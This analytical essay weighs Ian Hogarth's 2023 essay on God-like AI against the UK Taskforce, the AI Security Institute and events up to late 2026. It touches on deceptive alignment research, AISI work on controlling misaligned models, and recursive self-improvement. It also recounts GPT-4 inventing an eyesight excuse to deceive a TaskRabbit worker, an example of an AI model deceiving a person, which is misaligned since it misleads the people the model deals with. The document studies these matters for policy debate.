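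The Taskforce depended on the labs for models that these researchers could test. The day after Hogarth's appointment, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share. In September Hogarth wrote that they had committed to "deep model access", so his researchers would not be constrained. By 30 October the promise was of "early and deeper access", but he was still working with the companies "to secure" it. The Taskforce was therefore still negotiating at least part of its access four months after Sunak's announcement and two days before the summit.

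The Taskforce made firmer progress on computing power. It helped the department and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of advanced chips that Taskforce researchers could use once it was built. Hogarth was much less keen on a British language model, one of the hopes behind the original plan. When Baroness Stowell asked whether there would ever be one, he said a frontier model cost perhaps $100 million to train and the government shouldn't rush to spend the money. He suggested that adapting an older open model might be a better use of it.

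In September he changed the Taskforce's name from Foundation Model to Frontier AI, which narrowed its subject to the most capable systems. In a statement to UK Parliament that month, the government still described the £100 million as a way to help Britain adopt safe AI, its original purpose. Hogarth told the peers that he hadn't abandoned the opportunities, but that it was "a sequencing challenge" and the security risks came first.

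### Cyberattacks, pathogens and loss of control

Hogarth's public case for the Taskforce gave the impression that it worked mainly on near-term dangers. He opened the September report with the examples of AI making cyberattacks easier and AI making biological threats worse. He used both examples again in the Lords, and reminded peers of WannaCry, the ransomware attack that disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and cost £90 million. Neither progress report uses the phrase "God-like AI" or mentions extinction.

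The research programme was broader than that. Even in September, the partners included ARC Evals and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In October Hogarth added Apollo Research, which studies "deceptive alignment", where a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. He wrote that Apollo was helping the Taskforce understand the potential loss of human control over AI systems. The team prepared ten-minute demonstrations for the summit on four subjects: misuse (including cyberattacks and pathogens), societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Loss of control is Hogarth's central fear in the essay, and unpredictable progress resembles his claim that abilities arrive in jumps.

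So the Taskforce did not drop the essay's main worry, although it may well have spent most of its time on other things. Neither report breaks down money or staff by subject. National security was also an easier argument to make to ministers and peers, and it didn't require them to believe in superintelligence. Hogarth also had a case on the merits for starting there, because people already knew what a serious cyberattack looked like, while researchers were still working out how to test for loss of control.

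### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Ministers and senior officials had talked to more than 30 countries beforehand. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, which was some evidence against the view that China would never discuss the subject. Governments and leading companies agreed on "the significance of advanced AI risks and the importance of testing", according to the AI Safety Institute's *First AI Safety Summit*, but they did not agree to slow down.

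Two days earlier, Hogarth had hoped for a little more, writing that the demonstrations should make people see the need for "coordinated action" before companies developed and deployed more capable systems. He expected a handful of companies to finish training such systems in the first half of 2024. The remark about coordinated action is about as close as either progress report comes to the argument of his essay.

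Sunak had announced on 26 October that the Taskforce's work would continue in a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Officials quoted I. J. Good, the mathematician who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, on why it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists the three priorities they gave AISI as evaluating advanced models, doing basic safety research and exchanging information. None of these involves licensing or stopping a model.

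### The proposals compared

Longreads summarised the essay as asking companies to invest more in alignment, collaborate, focus on safety and be open to some government oversight. The Taskforce did very well by that standard, but Hogarth had asked for much more.

| Proposal in the essay | What the government did in 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Far more research on alignment | Hired a safety research team, mostly to evaluate models, and recruited 11 partners | Largely matched |
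| Independent experts to cross-examine the labs | Prepared to test models with the labs' consent | Weakened |
| AI leaders to testify under oath | Sunak met three of them, and they agreed to cooperate | Weakened |
| Labs to coordinate closely or merge | Brought companies together at the summit | Mostly absent |
| Control of access to frontier hardware during 2023 | Invested in chips for public researchers, but set no limits for the labs | Absent |
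| A Cern-like organisation in place of the AI companies | Founded a national institute and left the companies as they were | Absent |
| The Island | Nothing | Absent |

Evaluation, the closest match to the essay, is also a less exact match than it looks, because it shows what a model can do and how it behaves but doesn't align it. If the Taskforce had found in 2023 that a model could help somebody build a weapon, it could have warned ministers and the lab, but it had no legal power to stop the release. The "delegated authority" that ministers had promised Hogarth let him make decisions quickly inside government but gave him no authority over OpenAI.

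The loss of testimony under oath matters for a similar reason. Hogarth had wanted to ask the labs about their timelines and their confidence in alignment, and access to a model doesn't directly answer those questions. It does let outsiders check some of a lab's claims instead of taking its word, so in that respect testing was a better idea than a hearing, but the government could have done both.

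Some of the gaps had little to do with Hogarth. He had addressed his essay to governments in general, and a small British team could hardly turn American companies into a new Cern or control the world's supply of chips. Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the Lords that two, three or maybe four companies, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, built the frontier models. He left out DeepMind in London, but his point explains why Britain needed the labs' goodwill. It doesn't explain the missing hearings, which Hogarth, who answered a committee's questions himself that September, didn't ask for again in his progress reports or his evidence.

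As chair, he kept much of the essay's diagnosis. He told the peers that there was "a race occurring between companies and countries", and that AI's capabilities had outpaced the ability to make it safe. He repeatedly said that AI companies should not go on "marking their own homework". But he was kinder to the people running those companies than he had been in the essay, and described their efforts to assess their own models as "earnest". He had an obvious reason to be polite, since he needed the labs to open their models voluntarily.

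In the essay, Hogarth drew the idea of the Island from the strict rules for gain-of-function research on viruses. In the Lords he used the same comparison more narrowly, to argue against releasing every model openly, since nobody does gain-of-function research in the open. He added that a closed system gives a government "something closer to an off switch". This is a sensible point about open models, but it leaves the leading closed labs, which he had wanted to stop, free to carry on.

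Hogarth came closest to contradicting the essay near the end of his October report, where he quoted John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on nuclear weapons. Von Neumann wrote in 1955 that "the only safety possible is relative" and that it depends on day-to-day judgement. Hogarth said this still rang true. In the essay, six months earlier, he had proposed banning companies from selling a God-like AI until it was provably safe.

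## The essay's forecasts and proposals against events, 2024 to December 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that grew out of the work of Sevilla and colleagues, has estimated the training compute of hundreds of models, so Hogarth's numbers are now easy to check. The smaller problem with them is a mislabelled unit. He wrote 10²⁴ FLOPS, which is a speed a million times that of the best supercomputer of 2022 (about 10¹⁸ operations per second). He meant 10²⁴ FLOP, a total number of operations that the same supercomputer could in principle perform in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

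Hogarth's figure for the largest training run of 2012, 10¹⁶ FLOP, was further off. Epoch estimates that AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom that year, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, nearly 50 times more. For Google's PaLM, one of the largest models published in 2022, Epoch estimates 2.5 × 10²⁴. By these estimates, training compute rose about 5 millionfold in ten years, doubling roughly every five and a half months. Hogarth's figure of a hundred millionfold was nearly 20 times too high.

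Hogarth also expected models trained in 2024 to use as much as 100 times the compute of the largest existing ones. Epoch puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a hundredfold increase would have meant 2 × 10²⁷. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, among the largest models of 2024 with a published figure, used 3.8 × 10²⁵, less than twice as much as GPT-4. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025 and presumably trained partly in 2024, probably used about 20 times as much as GPT-4. That fits Epoch's 2024 finding that frontier training compute was growing four to five times a year, or 16 to 25 times over two years.

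Hogarth's forecast was much too high when measured against GPT-4, which was already out when he wrote. It looks better if he was counting from the 10²⁴ in his own table, as he may have done because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's compute secret. From that figure, Llama was a 38-fold increase and Grok 3 an increase of several hundred times. He also wrote "as much as", which allows for a smaller increase.

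OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, which Hogarth used as evidence, has held up less well. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that this figure came from a comparison with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it once. Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates in July, and the 42nd on the essays. Among people who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. GPT-4 still scored much higher than GPT-3.5 (298 points out of 400, up from 213), which supports Hogarth's claim of a jump.

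In *Did GPT-4 Hire And Then Lie To a Task Rabbit Worker to Solve a CAPTCHA?* (2023), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the TaskRabbit story against the Alignment Research Center's own account and found that people had helped GPT-4 much more than the popular version suggests. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and carried out the model's instructions because it couldn't browse the web. The model did invent the excuse about its eyesight, so the episode is a fair example of a model deceiving somebody. But it is poor evidence that GPT-4 could pursue a plan by itself, which Hogarth needed to support his claim of "power-seeking".

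### The race, China and the chips

Hogarth was right that the race would continue, though few people would have predicted otherwise. By mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4.

His view that China was unlikely to race ahead has also held up so far, but the margin is shrinking. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the successor to his Taskforce, compared leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones on cyber tasks. It found in 2026 that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison covered only cyber tasks and did not test closed Chinese models, which could be better. Still, the narrower gap is a problem for anyone who wants the Western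 labs to stop by themselves, because the pause of at least six months that the pause letter asked for could now use up the whole lead.

Hogarth gave two reasons for not worrying about China, and this measure doesn't test either very well. American sanctions may have kept the gap from closing. The Communist party has let Chinese companies get close to the frontier and give their models away, but nobody has yet built the kind of machine Hogarth thought the party would forbid.

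Hogarth wanted governments to control access to frontier hardware during 2023. American export rules restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but no government rationed them among the leading Western labs that year. It was probably not the last chance to do so, because the largest training runs now need even more chips and are harder to hide. But waiting made the politics harder, since a limit set at GPT-4's level would have affected very few companies in 2023 and dozens of models from many developers by 2025.

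### Did it take a catastrophe?

Hogarth had thought it would probably take a catastrophe for the public and governments to take the danger seriously. He was wrong about Britain, where Rishi Sunak took up AI safety within months, without a catastrophe, and appointed Hogarth to a government role.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, seems at first to be a better example. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, days after a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offline. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports his view that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it, although investigators were still looking into the cause. Burnham also told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted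 attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that two days later the AI minister advised people to open a second bank account in case of similar attacks.

But Burnham had taken up the subject before the attack. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* describes his September speech to the United Nations, in which he asked for "a single set of global principles and standards" and offered Britain as an "honest broker". The attack probably made his case more urgent and easier to explain to voters. It was also much less severe than the catastrophe Hogarth had in mind. Neither prime minister adopted the essay's harsher controls, so it's still possible that only a catastrophe would lead a government to do so.

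### From the Safety Institute to the letter of November 2026

In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Although the new name suggested more focus on criminals and hostile states and less on AI escaping control, the government told Parliament that it would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and that it was aware of future risks as well as current ones. It cited a report led by Yoshua Bengio, which warned that the danger might not come only from malicious people. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology repeated the warning in a letter that also stressed AISI's work with military scientists and the intelligence agencies.

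AISI's later research supports what the ministers said. In mid-2026 the renamed AI Safety Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its research covered alignment, ways of controlling models that are "somewhat misaligned", and whether AI systems could copy themselves or do their own AI research. It was also distributing more than £15 million in grants. Alignment research was one of Hogarth's main requests in the essay, and the institute was now doing some as well as testing models.

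AISI changed its leaders more often than it changed its focus. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, would take over from the founding director, Oliver Ilott. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director, and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. Burnikell had worked on the project since it was the Foundation Model Taskforce, where he was head of safety, according to his government profile, *Nate Burnikell*.

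On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. They believed, while remaining very unsure, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

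The essay ended by predicting that AI would eventually improve itself without humans. That hasn't happened, but Hogarth gave no date, so he hasn't been proved wrong, and the letter describes progress in that direction. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports one of the letter's examples, that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. This shows that the agents did a lot of work, but not that they could have done it without the researchers.

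Some of the coverage made the letter sound more certain than it was. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), credited AISI with the view that self-improvement without humans "has come a lot closer in recent months". But a transcript published by Liam Byrne, one of the MPs who questioned the prime minister, shows that Burnham added those words himself, between two passages he read out from the letter (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

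The letter and the essay agree most closely about alignment. Hogarth had called it unsolved, and de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. It is discouraging for a government institute to report this after three and a half years and a great deal of research, and the letter supports Hogarth's diagnosis better than anything he could cite in 2023.

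But the letter's tone is very different from the essay's. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote about capabilities and oversight and hedged their central claim, while Hogarth wrote about God-like AI. That kind of vocabulary still draws criticism. In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan argues that stories about all-powerful machines make a few companies' plans look inevitable and distract from the harm that existing systems do. Timnit Gebru's institute had made much the same argument in 2023. The criticism applies better to Hogarth's title than to the letter, whose argument doesn't require a God-like machine, because a system could exceed its supervisors' ability to oversee it while being fairly ordinary in other ways. AISI does have an interest in the subject, since Burnham's government had just put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber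 defences and protection for public services. But De Zoete and Burnikell probably wouldn't have included the words "highly uncertain" if they were exaggerating to get money.

### Is Hogarth still chair?

Hogarth chaired the AI Security Institute (AISI) for at least about three years, but it is unclear whether he was still chair in December 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, last updated in February 2025, gives the end of his term as 9 December 2025. He evidently stayed on, because AISI's website still named him as chair in June 2026, so secondary accounts that treat the 2025 date as his departure are probably wrong. Jade Leung, who had been AISI's chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September 2026, but the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) doesn't name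 the chair.

The same register lists terms that address some of the Lords committee's 2023 concerns about money, and they are stricter than Hogarth's critics could have known. He sold his shares in the AI companies Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although the rules did not require it. The sale price was the value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he gained nothing from any later rise. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged not to profit from them. He also agreed to stay out of decisions at Plural about companies directly within AISI's scope.

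Hogarth seems to have said little in public about the essay since he took the job, so it's hard to tell whether he still supports the Island proposal.

### Burnham's four principles and AISI's lack of power

Burnham used the letter to propose an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to reach while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He gave the committee four principles:

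- Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Transparency: developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent verification: outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, and might even work inside the labs.
- AI for good: developers aim for public benefit and keep their models away from bad actors.

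The second and third principles come close to the hearings Hogarth had wanted, with independent experts questioning the labs. Experts based inside a lab could learn more than a committee can in an afternoon. The first principle is harder to meet because, according to the letter, nobody knows how to guarantee it. Hogarth wanted companies to have to prove that a God-like system was safe before selling it, but Burnham hasn't said what should happen to a developer that fails the test.

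AISI can't stop such a developer either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October, the AI Security Institute (2026) said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It preferred to work with the industry on good practice, parts of which might later become formal standards. The obvious argument for this is that a company will show a friendly tester things it would hide from a regulator. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) think the arrangement has worked well. They credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

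Cavanaugh and Camilleri also describe how easily AISI can lose early access to models. In September the White House asked the leading labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, but it never had a legal right to it. They conclude that AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of firms that test AI, set requirements for those that check critical infrastructure, and do more research on subjects such as tracing the actions of AI agents.

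Those jobs are useful, but they wouldn't replace early access, which can let a government learn about a dangerous model before the public gets it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as demands for regulation grew. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. The law would be much less useful if the White House told American companies to keep their models in the United States, and it wouldn't cover models that a lab used only internally, where self-improvement would presumably begin.

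That is a good reason for Burnham to seek an international agreement, but also a reason to doubt he'll get one. Hours before Burnham spoke to the United Nations, Donald Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Burnham admitted that the world couldn't wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027.

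### The labs discuss slowing down

In 2023 readers had only Hogarth's word that many AI leaders wanted governments to step in, and there is now better evidence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called on governments to "pace the frontier". But companies that ask for oversight don't always make it easy. At the committee, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Byrne also asked whether the labs would go along with the four principles. Burnham answered that he had heard from some people in the labs that intervention was needed, and that "even they are becoming worried".

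Hogarth had also asked the labs to coordinate more closely or merge. No leading labs have merged, but Anthropic has slowed down slightly on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger AI. One lab's short delay probably won't slow the field much if the others continue, which is what Hogarth's picture of a race would suggest.

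On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to coordination. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), labs would agree on limits to how far AI could exceed human ability, and could pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. The proposal resembles Hogarth's Island but is milder, because it requires "adequate" safeguards rather than "provably safe" systems and has no government to enforce it.

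OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the model's average loss per token (a word or part of one), and OpenAI had accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller training runs. A lab could therefore estimate before training whether a model would break a limit. But a model's abilities are less closely tied to its loss. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and that labs could easily game it.

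Any agreement between the labs to slow down might also be illegal. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust exemption to allow safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers may well lose, since similar public statements are not in themselves an agreement. But a binding pact to delay products would be much easier to challenge in court, and a merger of the leading labs, which Hogarth had also suggested, would raise even more obvious competition problems. A limit imposed by governments would mostly avoid these problems.
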